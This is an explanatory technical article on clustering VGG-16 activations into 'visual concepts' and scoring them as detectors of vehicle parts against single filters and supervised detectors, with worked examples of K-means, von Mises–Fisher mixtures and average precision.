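# Visual concepts: clustering the activations of a convolutional network and testing the clusters as detectors of object parts

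## Feature vectors, semantic parts and how a detector is scored

A visual concept is a cluster of similar activation patterns inside a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition program that passes a picture through many layers of small learned filters. Alan Yuille's group, at the University of California, Los Angeles and Johns Hopkins University, proposed the idea in 2015 while studying networks that had learned only to name objects. Such a network trains on pictures with labels like "car" or "train", and nobody marks where the wheels are. The group investigated whether the network still represents wheels and, if so, whether a single filter responds to them or only a pattern across many filters does.

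Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, hypothesised that a network represents object parts in the pattern of activations across many filters. They were responding to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who had found, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, that some single filters in a network trained to recognise scenes detect whole objects.

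The choice between one unit and many comes from neuroscience. In 1972 Horace Barlow noted how few neurons are active at any moment and proposed that the brain codes sparsely. In its extreme form, this idea assigns one cell, or a handful, to each specific thing a person can recognise. Such a cell is known as a grandmother cell. By contrast, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues reported in 1986 that each cell in the motor cortex of monkeys fires for a wide range of arm movements, and that the direction of a reach can be read precisely only from many cells together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) name this debate as their inspiration in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, a fuller account of the same project.

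Neuroscientists still disagree about whether single cells are the right unit to study. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) examined neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain and found that, for most of them, a description in ordinary language was enough to generate new images with extreme predicted responses. This supports single cells but doesn't settle the question. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on convolutional networks has developed in much the same way as neuroscience. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

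Yuille's group also wanted building blocks for models of images. Pattern theory, which Ulf Grenander founded and David Mumford developed for vision, describes an image as a hierarchy of compositions from elementary building blocks, much as a grammar composes sentences from words. It was unclear what the blocks should be for images, and some earlier models used edges, which ignore most of an object's appearance. Wang and colleagues hoped to take the blocks from a trained network and assemble them into models that withstand occlusion, which makes ordinary networks fail in odd ways. When they pasted a guitar over a monkey in a jungle, the network classified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird, presumably because its training pictures included people with instruments and birds in jungles but no monkeys with guitars. More training pictures help only so far, because an object with ten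 parts, each either visible or hidden behind one of five occluders, allows 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million.

### What a convolutional layer puts out

Both papers by Yuille's group work mainly with VGG-16, one of the networks that Simonyan and Zisserman trained on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). It has thirteen convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers that produce the class scores. A filter in a convolutional layer is a block of weights that covers 3×3 positions of the layer below, through that layer's whole depth. The network slides the filter across the grid one position at a time. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. This produces a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position.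 A layer with 512 filters produces a stack of 512 maps.

Five pooling layers are interspersed with the convolutional layers. Each keeps only the largest value in every 2×2 square of a map, which halves the grid's width and height. After the fourth, pool-4, an image of 224×224 pixels is reduced to a grid of 14×14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart in the image (this spacing is the stride). Each position has 512 numbers, one per filter. This list is the position's feature vector, which the 2015 paper calls a population response. An image of this size therefore yields 196 feature vectors. A detector based on a single filter uses only one of the 512 numbers at each position.

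The whole list might detect a part that no single number detects. Suppose a layer had only two filters, one for curved edges and one for dark, rough texture. A wheel might give the values (0.8, 0.6), a headlight (0.9, 0.1) and a stretch of tarmac (0.1, 0.9). Any threshold on the first filter that accepts the wheel also accepts the headlight, and any such threshold on the second also accepts the tarmac. But a rule that accepts only vectors close to (0.8, 0.6) accepts the wheel and rejects the other two.

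The distinction between single units and populations is not absolute, though. Wang and colleagues point out that one can add a unit to the network whose weights are the coordinates of the pattern, and this unit then responds to wheels. The open question is whether training has already produced such a unit among the existing 512.

The receptive field of a position is the region of the input image that can affect its feature vector. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

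r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, and the product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs to that layer. A 3×3 convolution therefore widens the receptive field by twice this distance, and a 2×2 pooling widens it by the distance once. The sum for VGG-16 is as follows.

| Block of layers | Distance between inputs (pixels) | Added by convolutions | Added by pooling | Width after pooling |
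|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two convolutions) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 (two convolutions) | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 (three convolutions) | 4 | 24 | 4 | 44 |
| 4 (three convolutions) | 8 | 48 | 8 | 100 |
| 5 (three convolutions) | 16 | 96 | 16 | 212 |

So a pool-4 feature vector depends on a 100×100-pixel patch, a bit less than half as wide as the image. The last row matches the 212 pixels that Araujo and colleagues list for the full stack.

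A feature vector depends on a patch at most 100 pixels wide, and pixels near the centre of the patch affect it more than pixels at the rim because they reach it by more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence falls off like a Gaussian curve and that only a fraction of the patch matters in practice. With a stride of 16, neighbouring patches share 84 of their 100 pixel columns, so one wheel tends to activate several positions at once, and a detector has to discard the duplicate detections.

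A coarse grid also blurs the edges of parts, and newer networks have the same problem. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar and Gupta (2026) look for parts by grouping the features of DINO. This network learns without labels and computes one vector for each square patch of the image. Across more than 26,000 patches, they found that those on the boundary between two parts fit less clearly into any one group.

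### Clusters first, part labels afterwards

The original work uses K-means clustering, which sorts a set of vectors into K groups, with K fixed beforehand. The method starts with K centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors. Neither step can increase the total squared distance between the vectors and their centres, so the process eventually stops, though different starting centres might have led to a smaller total.

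This procedure uses no labels for parts such as wheels or windows, so testing whether the groups correspond to parts requires pictures in which people have marked them. A semantic part is a part of an object that people can name or describe. Wang and colleagues apply the term to the three-dimensional object, so it means the wheel of the car rather than a dark disc in the picture, but their labels follow this definition loosely. For the 2017 paper, the group marked 133 kinds of part on six classes of vehicle, including 39 on cars and ten on buses, each as a region of 100×100 pixels. Some have everyday names, such as headlight or licence plate. Others depend more on the view. One car part includes the side mirror, side window and windscreen, and another is the slanting line at the edge of the windscreen, running from top left to bottom right. Annotators worked from a one-sentence description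 and a few sample images.

The regions are exactly as wide as the receptive field at pool-4. Wang and colleagues focus on that layer because its clusters are closest in scale to the marked parts. This match in size probably raises the scores.

A keypoint is a single annotated point on an object, such as a headlight or a corner of the windscreen. The vehicle pictures come from PASCAL3D+, a public collection that already had keypoints, but only about ten per object. The group typically extracted around 200 clusters per class. Most of these had no keypoint near what they responded to, so a low score on keypoints was weak evidence against them. The group therefore marked semantic parts, which together cover almost every pixel of each vehicle.

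Clusters that form without part labels and then coincide with wheels are evidence that the activations group by part on their own. Training a detector directly on the part labels would have been easier, but its success would show only that the 512 numbers contain enough information to tell a wheel from everything else. The activations might still not group by part, because training on labels can pick out a distinction that hardly affects how the feature vectors lie relative to one another.

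The clustering still relies on object labels and bounding boxes, because the group clusters one object class at a time, on images cropped to the object and scaled to a common size. Scoring also uses part labels to choose which of the roughly 200 clusters represents a given part. In *Deep Compositional Networks*, a talk that looks back on the project, Yuille restricts the findings to vehicles, which are rigid, at a fixed scale.

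Hu and colleagues stress that a network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. A cluster that coincides with wheels therefore does not prove that the network relies on wheels to classify an image as a car. Showing that it does would require removing or altering the wheel information and checking whether the classification changes.

### Scoring a ranked list of detections

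A visual concept fires at a position if the distance between the feature vector there and the cluster's centre is below a threshold. A low threshold gives few detections, most of them correct, and raising it finds more of the parts but also adds more mistakes. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true parts that the detector finds. Since each threshold gives a different pair of values, one ranks all detections from most to least confident (for a visual concept, from the smallest distance to the largest) and computes precision and recall at each point in the list.

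Take a set of test pictures with four wheels, A to D, and a detector that returns six detections.

| Rank | What the detector found | Correct | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wheel A | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | wheel B | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wheel A again | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | wheel C | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | a headlight | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.75 |
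| 6 | a patch of road | no | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.75 |

The third detection counts as an error under the rules of the PASCAL challenge, an annual object recognition contest that set the standard for this kind of test. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that five detections of one object count as one success and four errors.

Average precision (AP) condenses the list into one number. In the form that the documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* gives, one multiplies the precision at each rank by the gain in recall since the rank before, and adds up the products. Only ranks 1, 2 and 4 bring a gain, of 0.25 each, so AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Wheel D never turns up and contributes nothing. The order matters a great deal: if the headlight stood at the top of the list and everything else moved down accordingly,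 the same six detections would score 0.44. (Until 2009 the PASCAL contest read precision off at eleven fixed levels of recall, which gives 0.68 for the list above.)

Scoring a detector requires a rule for which detections are correct. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Under the PASCAL rule, the IoU must be more than 0.5, so a predicted box the same size as the true box can be shifted sideways by just under a third of its width. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), which studies single filters and combinations of them, uses a threshold of 0.4 for object parts.

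Wang and colleagues instead count a hit when a visual concept fires within 56 pixels of the part's marked centre, in images whose shorter side measures 224 pixels. This rule is generous, since two 100×100-pixel boxes whose centres lie 56 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.22 to 0.28, depending on the direction of the shift, and would fail both of the other tests. An AP from these experiments can therefore be compared with other scores under the same rule, such as those of single filters on the same pictures, but not with published figures for detectors that had to meet an IoU threshold.

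AP also depends on how common a part is. A detector that ranks its candidates at random has an AP roughly equal to the share of candidates that are correct, so an AP of 0.30 is poor for a part that makes up a third of the candidates but good for one that makes up a hundredth. Everingham and colleagues introduced a normalised version of AP for this reason. The visual-concept papers report unnormalised AP and its mean over all parts of a class (mAP), which weights rare and common parts equally.

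## Clustering the feature vectors into visual concepts

For each object class, Yuille's group turns a set of pictures into about 200 cluster centres in the steps below. Wang and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure. *Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the 2015 paper, gives more detail on some steps.

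1. Crop each picture to the bounding box around the object.
2. Resize the crop, keeping its proportions, so that the shorter side measures 224 pixels.
3. Run the crop through VGG-16 and read off the feature vectors at pool-4.
4. Scale every vector to length one.
5. Draw about 100 vectors at random from each picture and put them all in one pool, without any record of the picture or position they came from.
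6. Group the pool with K-means, using starting centres chosen by a method known as k-means++.
7. Merge clusters that largely overlap (the group reports results with and without this step).

### Bringing the objects to one size

A pool-4 feature vector depends on a patch at most 100 pixels wide, whatever the size of the object. At the group's chosen scale, a car wheel fits into such a patch. If the car were twice as large, the patch would hold only a piece of tyre and rim, and if it were half as large, the patch would also include the bumper and the road. The three patches give different feature vectors, so without a common scale, K-means would need a separate cluster for each size of wheel or would mix wheels with other things. This failure is visible in the patches nearest to each cluster centre, where the same part appears under several centres, at a different size under each.

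Wang, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects*, measured how much scale matters at test time. When they used the true bounding box to resize each object to the training size, single visual concepts reached an mAP of 0.31 across six classes of vehicle. They then withheld the box and estimated the size by trying each picture at ten sizes and averaging the sizes at which each part scored highest. The mAP fell to 0.16. Bicycles had the smallest proportional drop, from 0.62 to 0.48, while buses fell from 0.28 to 0.07 and trains from 0.14 to 0.02.

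The size estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.35, and for trains by about 1.5. Part of the loss probably comes from the scoring rule, which here required an IoU of at least 0.5. Even if it is correctly centred, a box 1.35 times too wide and too high has an IoU of 0.55, and one 1.5 times too wide and too high falls below the threshold. The rest comes from the mismatch between the patches that the cluster centres represent and those in the test picture.

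Cropping also keeps most of the background out of the pool. Some remains in the corners of each box, and K-means treats vectors from the sky the same way as vectors from a wing, so a few clusters always represent background.

The random sample mainly saves computation. A crop of 336×224 pixels has 21×14 = 294 positions, so sampling 100 vectors keeps about a third of them. Neighbouring patches overlap so much that sampling loses little information, but a small part that appears in few pictures may contribute too few vectors to get its own cluster centre.

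### Keeping the direction and discarding the length

A feature vector's direction is the pattern of activation across the 512 filters, and its length is the overall strength of that activation. Step 4 removes the length. For example, a layer with only two filters might receive four patches, two of wheels and two of tarmac, with one of each pair in high contrast and the other in low contrast.

| Patch | Feature vector | Length | Scaled to length one |
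|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, high contrast | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.80, 0.60) |
| Wheel, low contrast | (2.4, 0.7) | 2.5 | (0.96, 0.28) |
| Tarmac, high contrast | (2.8, 9.6) | 10 | (0.28, 0.96) |
| Tarmac, low contrast | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | (0, 1) |

With two clusters, grouping the unscaled vectors by contrast gives the smallest total squared distance, 24.5, compared with 58.9 for grouping them into wheels and tarmac. After scaling, separating wheels from tarmac gives a total of 0.10, compared with 0.92 for grouping by contrast.

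Wang and colleagues found scaling critical in their tests on cars, but it did not help single filters, whose mAP on car keypoints was 0.38 without scaling and 0.37 with it. They concluded that the direction of the response carries the visual information. However, after scaling, a nearly blank patch that hardly activates the network counts as much as a sharp picture of a wheel.

Scaling also ties distance to angle. For two vectors f and g of length one,

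‖f − g‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 f·g = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. A distance of 0.7 therefore means a cosine of 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755, or an angle of about 41 degrees. Pool-4 values are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and two scaled vectors are at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. (In the 2017 paper the square is missing on the left-hand side. Anyone who used the printed version would convert a distance of 0.7 into a cosine of 0.65.)

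### Running K-means

With fₚ for the feature vectors and cₖ for the centres, K-means tries to minimise

F = Σₚ Σₖ Vₚₖ ‖fₚ − cₖ‖²

Here Vₚₖ is 1 if cₖ is the nearest centre to fₚ, and 0 otherwise. Each vector therefore belongs to exactly one cluster, even if its patch shows both a mirror and a window. Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation drop this restriction. Because F is a sum over all vectors, surfaces that fill many positions, such as the side of a bus, affect the centres' locations more than a small lamp does.

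In the example, the centre of the two wheel vectors is their average, (0.88, 0.44), and the centre of the tarmac vectors is (0.14, 0.98). These centres have lengths 0.984 and 0.990. The average of vectors of length one is always shorter than one unless the vectors are identical, and it is shorter the more they spread out. The mean squared distance of a cluster's vectors from their centre c is exactly 1 − ‖c‖², which for the wheels is 1 − 0.968 = 0.032.

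The formula that links distance to cosine is therefore only approximate for the distance to a K-means centre. The exact formula is ‖f − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2 f·c. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine of 0.73 if the centre has length 0.9, and 0.71 if it has length 0.7. With the same threshold, a loose cluster, whose centre is shorter, fires over a slightly wider range of angles than a tight one.

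In the real network a centre has 512 coordinates, most of them small. Wang and colleagues report that six to ten filters typically respond strongly in a cluster, and that each cluster contains 400 to 4,000 patches. A visual concept is thus a pattern over a handful of filters rather than the response of a single one.

Finding the best centres is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds them. The result of K-means depends on the starting centres. If two of them fall into the same natural group and two other groups get none, those other groups may permanently share a centre. The resulting visual concept shows two unrelated kinds of patch. Running the clustering again from different starting centres usually removes this concept or changes which kinds of patch it combines.

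Arthur and Vassilvitskii's *k-means++* makes such starts less likely. It picks the first centre at random from the data points, then picks each further centre so that a point's chance of being chosen is proportional to D², its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. Suppose the first centre in the example is the high-contrast wheel. The squared distances to the other three vectors are 0.128 for the second wheel and 0.40 and 0.80 for the two patches of tarmac. The second centre is therefore a patch of tarmac with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.67 if all three vectors were equally likely.

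Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected value of F after this seeding is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the optimum. For K = 512, this is a factor of 66, which is a weak guarantee, but plain K-means has no such guarantee. On artificial data with 25 well-separated groups, K-means with 25 random starting centres ended with an average F of about 48,000 over 20 runs, compared with 15.8 with the new seeding. Feature vectors of car patches don't form such clean groups, so the difference there is likely to be smaller.

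### How many clusters

There is no obvious value for K. An object that varies more in shape and appearance needs more clusters, but too many clusters would overfit the available pictures. Wang and colleagues tried several values on cars and measured how well the clusters detected keypoints. For each keypoint, they took the cluster with the highest AP, and they did the same for single filters.

| Detector | Wheel | Windscreen | Rear window | Headlight | Rear light | Front | Side | mAP |
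|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Best of 64 clusters | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Best of 256 clusters | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Best of 512 clusters | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Best of 176 clusters after merging | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

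The mean rises slowly with K, by 0.08 from 64 clusters to 512. Some of this gain may come just from having more candidates, since the best of 512 will tend to beat the best of 64 even if the clusters are no better. The comparison between 512 clusters and single filters doesn't have this problem, because pool-4 also has 512 filters.

The number of clusters, K, affects some keypoints much more than others. Wheel detection is already nearly solved with 64 clusters. Almost three quarters of the gain between 64 and 512 clusters comes from headlights and rear lights, which are small and presumably share their clusters with other things when there are few clusters. With 64 clusters, both kinds of light and the rear window score lower than with the best single filter. Too small a K therefore affects small parts first, and an average over all keypoints can hide this.

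### Merging clusters that overlap

A large K has the opposite fault. It splits one kind of patch among several centres, which makes the set of visual concepts longer and harder to read. The group therefore starts with many clusters and merges some of them. To decide where to begin, they rank the clusters by the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of two clusters with the distance between their centres:

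DB(k) = max over m ≠ k of (σₖ + σₘ) / ‖cₖ − cₘ‖

σₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ ‖fₚ − cₖ‖, summed over the nₖ vectors in cluster k

The maximum comes from the neighbour that cluster k overlaps most, so a low value means that the cluster is tight and far from all others. Statisticians generally average DB(k) over all clusters, but the group needs the separate values. In the example of wheels and tarmac, σ is 0.179 for the wheels and 0.141 for the tarmac, and the centres are 0.916 apart, which gives (0.179 + 0.141)/0.916 = 0.35. The 2017 paper has a squared distance in the formula for σₖ, although its text describes an average distance. With squares, the result would be 0.06 and would depend on the unit of distance, which a ratio of spread to separation shouldn't do.

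A cluster of one vector has no spread and could rank high for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues therefore rank the clusters by λ·CNT(k) − DB(k), where CNT(k) is the cluster's share of all vectors and λ is a weight. They start with the highest-ranked cluster and find the radius around its centre that contains 95% of its vectors. They then merge into this cluster any lower-ranked cluster that has more than half of its vectors within that radius. They repeat this down the ranking until they have dealt with every cluster.

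Merging reduced the number of clusters for cars from 512 to 176 (166 in the early version of the paper). The other classes had between 201 clusters (buses) and 257 (motorbikes) after merging. The mAP on car keypoints after merging was 0.45, the same as for 256 clusters without merging.

Merging lowered the average AP from 0.53 to 0.50 for bicycles and from 0.51 to 0.45 for motorbikes, differences that Wang and colleagues call fairly small. But the loss is concentrated in a few parts. The AP for car headlights dropped from 0.53 to 0.41, and for motorbike seats from 0.43 to 0.25, close to the 0.22 of the best single filter. The merging rule is a likely cause. A cluster with widely scattered vectors has a large radius, and if it ranks high because of its size, it can absorb a smaller cluster that was a good detector of one part. Merging helps produce a list that a person can look through, but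 someone who wants the best detector for a particular part would do better to keep all the clusters.

### Which layer to cluster

The same procedure works at any layer, and the layer's receptive field determines the size of the parts it can find. At pool-3, each vector depends on a 44×44-pixel area, which is smaller than most of the marked parts, and the clusters match the keypoints poorly. At pool-5, where the receptive field is 212 pixels wide, Wang and colleagues obtained an mAP of 0.47 on car keypoints, slightly above the 0.45 for the merged clusters at pool-4.

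Large parts are detected better at pool-5 than at pool-4. The AP rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for the windscreen and from 0.18 to 0.29 for the side of the car, while it fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for wheels and from 0.36 to 0.29 for rear lights. The headlight seems to be an exception, since it is a small part and its AP rose from 0.41 to 0.55. But most of this apparent advantage arises because merging lowered the headlight's AP at pool-4 from 0.53 to 0.41.

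Wang and colleagues also note that pool-5 clusters look less uniform when the crops cover the full receptive field around each position, because the outer region hardly affects the vector and can show almost anything. Crops this large can therefore make a cluster look worse than it is.

The right layer to cluster depends on the size of the images. In *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017) used 84×84-pixel images and a shallower network related to VGG-16. They clustered the vectors from pool-3, each of which depends on a region of 36×36 pixels. This region spans 43% of the image's width, nearly the same proportion as 100 pixels out of 224.

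### Clustering by direction alone

K-means treats scaled vectors as ordinary points in space, which is why its centres come out shorter than one. A mixture of von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distributions is a probabilistic alternative for vectors whose length carries no information. It follows from the Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian with the same spread s in all directions around a centre μ has a density proportional to exp(−‖f − μ‖²/2s²). If f and μ both have length one, the squared distance equals 2(1 − μ·f), and the density becomes proportional to exp(μ·f/s²). With κ = 1/s², this is the vMF density:

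P(f | μ, κ) = C(κ) exp(κ μ·f)

C(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / [(2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2 − 1)(κ)]

The factor C(κ) makes the total probability one, d is the number of coordinates (512 here), and I is a modified Bessel function, which has no simpler expression. The concentration κ determines how closely the vectors gather around the direction μ. At κ = 0, all directions are equally likely.

Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, worked out how to fit a mixture of such distributions to data with many dimensions, mainly texts and gene measurements. Like K-means, their method alternates between two steps. The first gives each vector a probability of belonging to each cluster, in place of a single assignment. If all clusters have the same κ and are equally common, the constants cancel and the probability for cluster k is

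qₖ(f) = exp(κ μₖ·f) / Σₘ exp(κ μₘ·f)

This is the softmax function, which classification networks use to turn their scores into probabilities. Scaling the two centres from the example to length one gives (0.894, 0.447) for wheels and (0.141, 0.990) for tarmac. The high-contrast wheel, (0.8, 0.6), has a cosine of 0.984 with the first and 0.707 with the second. Its probability of belonging to the wheel cluster is 0.57 if κ = 1 and 0.94 if κ = 10. As κ grows, this probability approaches one, and the assignment approaches that of K-means, which puts each vector entirely in one cluster.

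The second step recomputes each cluster's centre by adding up all vectors, each multiplied by its probability of belonging to the cluster, and scaling the sum to length one. K-means keeps the length of the average in the centre, whereas this method uses the length of the weighted average to set κ. Banerjee and colleagues show that the best κ for a cluster is the one for which I_(d/2)(κ) / I_(d/2 − 1)(κ) equals that length, which has to be solved by numerical approximation. If each vector in the example belongs to only one cluster, the wheel vectors, whose average has length 0.984, give a κ of about 31, and the slightly tighter tarmac vectors give about 50. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, a separate κ for each cluster improved the results, especially where clusters were hard to separate. If all clusters share one κ and every vector belongs to only one cluster, the method reduces to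 K-means with cosines in place of distances.

For visual concepts, the choice between K-means and the vMF version makes little difference to detection. Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with both, using one constant κ for the vMF version. The vMF version appealed to them because it fits inside the network. An added neuron whose weights are the coordinates of μₖ computes μₖ·f at each position. A softmax over a set of these neurons, which the group calls vc-neurons, gives the probability of each cluster at that position. The cluster centres are then ordinary network weights. This idea later became part of a classifier for occluded objects.

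One can also learn these weights in the way networks usually learn, by making small changes that reduce a cost. Up to a constant, the cost is the negative log-likelihood of the feature vectors:

L = −Σₚ log Σₖ exp(κ μₖ·fₚ)

When the rest of the network is fixed, the feature vectors are fixed too, so the centres have to spread out to be near them. Wang and colleagues also tried training the network and the centres together by adding this clustering loss to the network's usual loss, but they report that this risked collapsing the feature vectors and the visual concepts to a trivial solution.

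The clustering cost L is lowest when every μₖ·fₚ equals one, the maximum for a cosine. This happens if all feature vectors and all centres point in the same direction, in which case the clusters fit perfectly but distinguish nothing. Only the classification cost counteracts this, because a network whose pool-4 vectors are all alike cannot distinguish a car from a train. If the clustering cost keeps falling while the centres become more and more similar, that is a warning sign.

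### One class or several

Clustering cars separately from buses means that all 200 or so centres can be used to distinguish parts of cars. Deng and colleagues could not do this because they wanted to recognise new classes from a few examples, and five pictures of a car are too few to cluster separately. They instead pooled the vectors of all the new classes and fitted one vMF mixture to them. They also excluded the new classes from the network's training. For the test on PASCAL3D+, which has twelve object classes, they removed all related classes from ImageNet and trained VGG-16 on the remaining 956.

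The clusters were still recognisable across the experiments, and included sofa cushions, side windows of trains and bicycle wheels. Many fired mainly on one or two classes, although the clustering used no class labels. Finding recognisable clusters therefore doesn't strictly require a separate run for each class or a network with class information.

The number of clusters mattered little for naming objects. With five example pictures per class, one of the two models named the object correctly in 64.4% of cases with 120 visual concepts, 66.0% with 200 and 66.5% with 300. But naming an object is a less demanding test than finding its headlights, because a few distinctive parts are enough. If no two classes share clusters, 200 clusters give each of the twelve classes about 17. Even with 64 clusters for cars alone, the lights scored worse than with single filters.

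Deng and colleagues also use two quantities to help check a set of clusters before any part labels exist. Coverage is the share of grid positions at which at least one visual concept fires, and the firing rate is the average number that fire per position. Raising the threshold increases both. Ideally, coverage is high and the firing rate is close to one, so that almost every position is described by a single visual concept. They chose the smallest threshold with an average coverage of at least 0.8. If the firing rate at that threshold is far above one, many clusters describe the same patches, and a smaller K or more merging is worth trying. If coverage reaches 0.8 only with a very loose threshold, the centres match much of the object poorly.

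## Scoring a visual concept against single filters and supervised detectors

Yuille's group tested whether a visual concept detects a part by comparing the places where it fires with the places where people had marked the part. They ran the same kind of test on single filters and on support vector machines. Of the three, only the support vector machines learn from part labels.

### Keypoints and dense part labels

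The keypoints come from PASCAL3D+, a collection that Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese (2014) describe in *Beyond PASCAL*. They gathered 3D computer models for each class and chose landmarks on each model, most of them corners. Hired annotators picked the model that most resembled the object in a picture, rotated it to line up with the object, and marked where each visible landmark appeared. The collection includes 22,394 pictures from ImageNet, in which the object is usually centred and unobstructed. Wang and colleagues report results on the ImageNet pictures of six vehicle classes, so their scores measure detection under good conditions.

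PASCAL3D+ labels a car's left and right front wheels differently. A patch 100 pixels wide seldom shows which side of the car a wheel is on, so Wang and colleagues merged such labels. They also dropped keypoints that rarely occur. This left 32 kinds of keypoint, ranging from four for motorbikes to seven for cars. Xiang and colleagues needed the keypoints to work out the camera's position, and some are awkward targets for a part detector. For example, a patch centred on an upper corner of a bus seen from the front lies mostly outside the bus.

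The group marked the semantic parts on the same roughly 10,000 pictures, which took about six times as many labels as the keypoints. They called the result ImageNetPart in 2015 and VehicleSemanticPart in 2017, by which time it had grown to 133 kinds of part. The published scores for single visual concepts cover only 100 of these. They leave out 14 of the 31 aeroplane parts and 7 of the 19 motorbike parts, among others.

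The group's part definitions favour detectors that match a single appearance. Each part represents one visual pattern, so an aeroplane's nose pointing to the right is a separate part. *Segment Any Vehicle* (2025), a newer collection with 97,471 part labels on 11,665 pictures, has only 13 part categories, so each has to cover many more appearances. A visual concept would probably score lower on such labels.

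### From distances to a score

The test uses pictures cropped to the object and scaled as they were for the clustering. Where detections of the same part overlap, non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the smallest distance to the cluster centre. The remaining detections from all test pictures are ranked by this distance in a single list, which is used to compute AP. A detection is correct if it is within 56 pixels of a marked centre of the part, and any other detection counts as an error. For a single filter, detections are ranked by the strength of the response instead of the distance.

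Wang and colleagues note that suppression can lower the score of a good detector. If two marked parts are close together, the stronger detection may remove a correct one.

The group also had to decide what the detector should distinguish the part from. A common approach is to cut out patches that show the part, mix them with patches that do not, and rank them. The result then depends on the mix, because a car's side window is easy to tell from the sky but hard to tell from the windscreen. In practice, people look for a part on an object that is already largely in view, so the group searched the whole cropped object, where most wrong answers are other parts of the same vehicle. This test is harder than one against random scenery, but it gives little information about how often a wheel concept would fire on a street without cars.

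With a tolerance of 56 pixels, some random detections count as correct. A circle with this radius covers 9,852 square pixels, or 13% of a 336×224 crop, so if a part appears once in every picture, a detector that fires at random places is right about 13% of the time. For such a part, an AP of around 0.13 is no evidence that a detector can find it.

### Patterns across filters against single filters

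The table gives Wang and colleagues' keypoint mAP results for each class, including those for a support vector machine trained on the keypoint labels.

| Class | Kinds of keypoint | Best single filter | Best concept, merged | Best concept, unmerged | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 7 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Bicycles | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Motorbikes | 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
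| Buses | 6 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Trains | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Aeroplanes | 5 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Visual concepts have a higher mean than single filters in every class, with or without merging. Averaged over the six classes, the mean is 0.34 for filters and 0.44 for unmerged concepts.

A filter scores higher than the best unmerged concept on four of the 32 keypoints: the nose of aeroplanes (0.41 against 0.31), two corners of buses and one corner of trains. All four lie on the outline of the vehicle, where the feature vector also reflects the background, which changes from picture to picture. A filter that responds to the corner itself may be less affected. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top of an aeroplane's rudder is also on the outline, and the visual concept scores higher there (0.47 against 0.25).

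The dense labels give a similar result. The group published these scores only for merged concepts.

| Class | Parts scored | Best single filter | Best concept, merged | Parts where the filter wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 35 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Bicycles | 13 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Buses | 9 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Trains | 14 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Aeroplanes | 17 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 3 |

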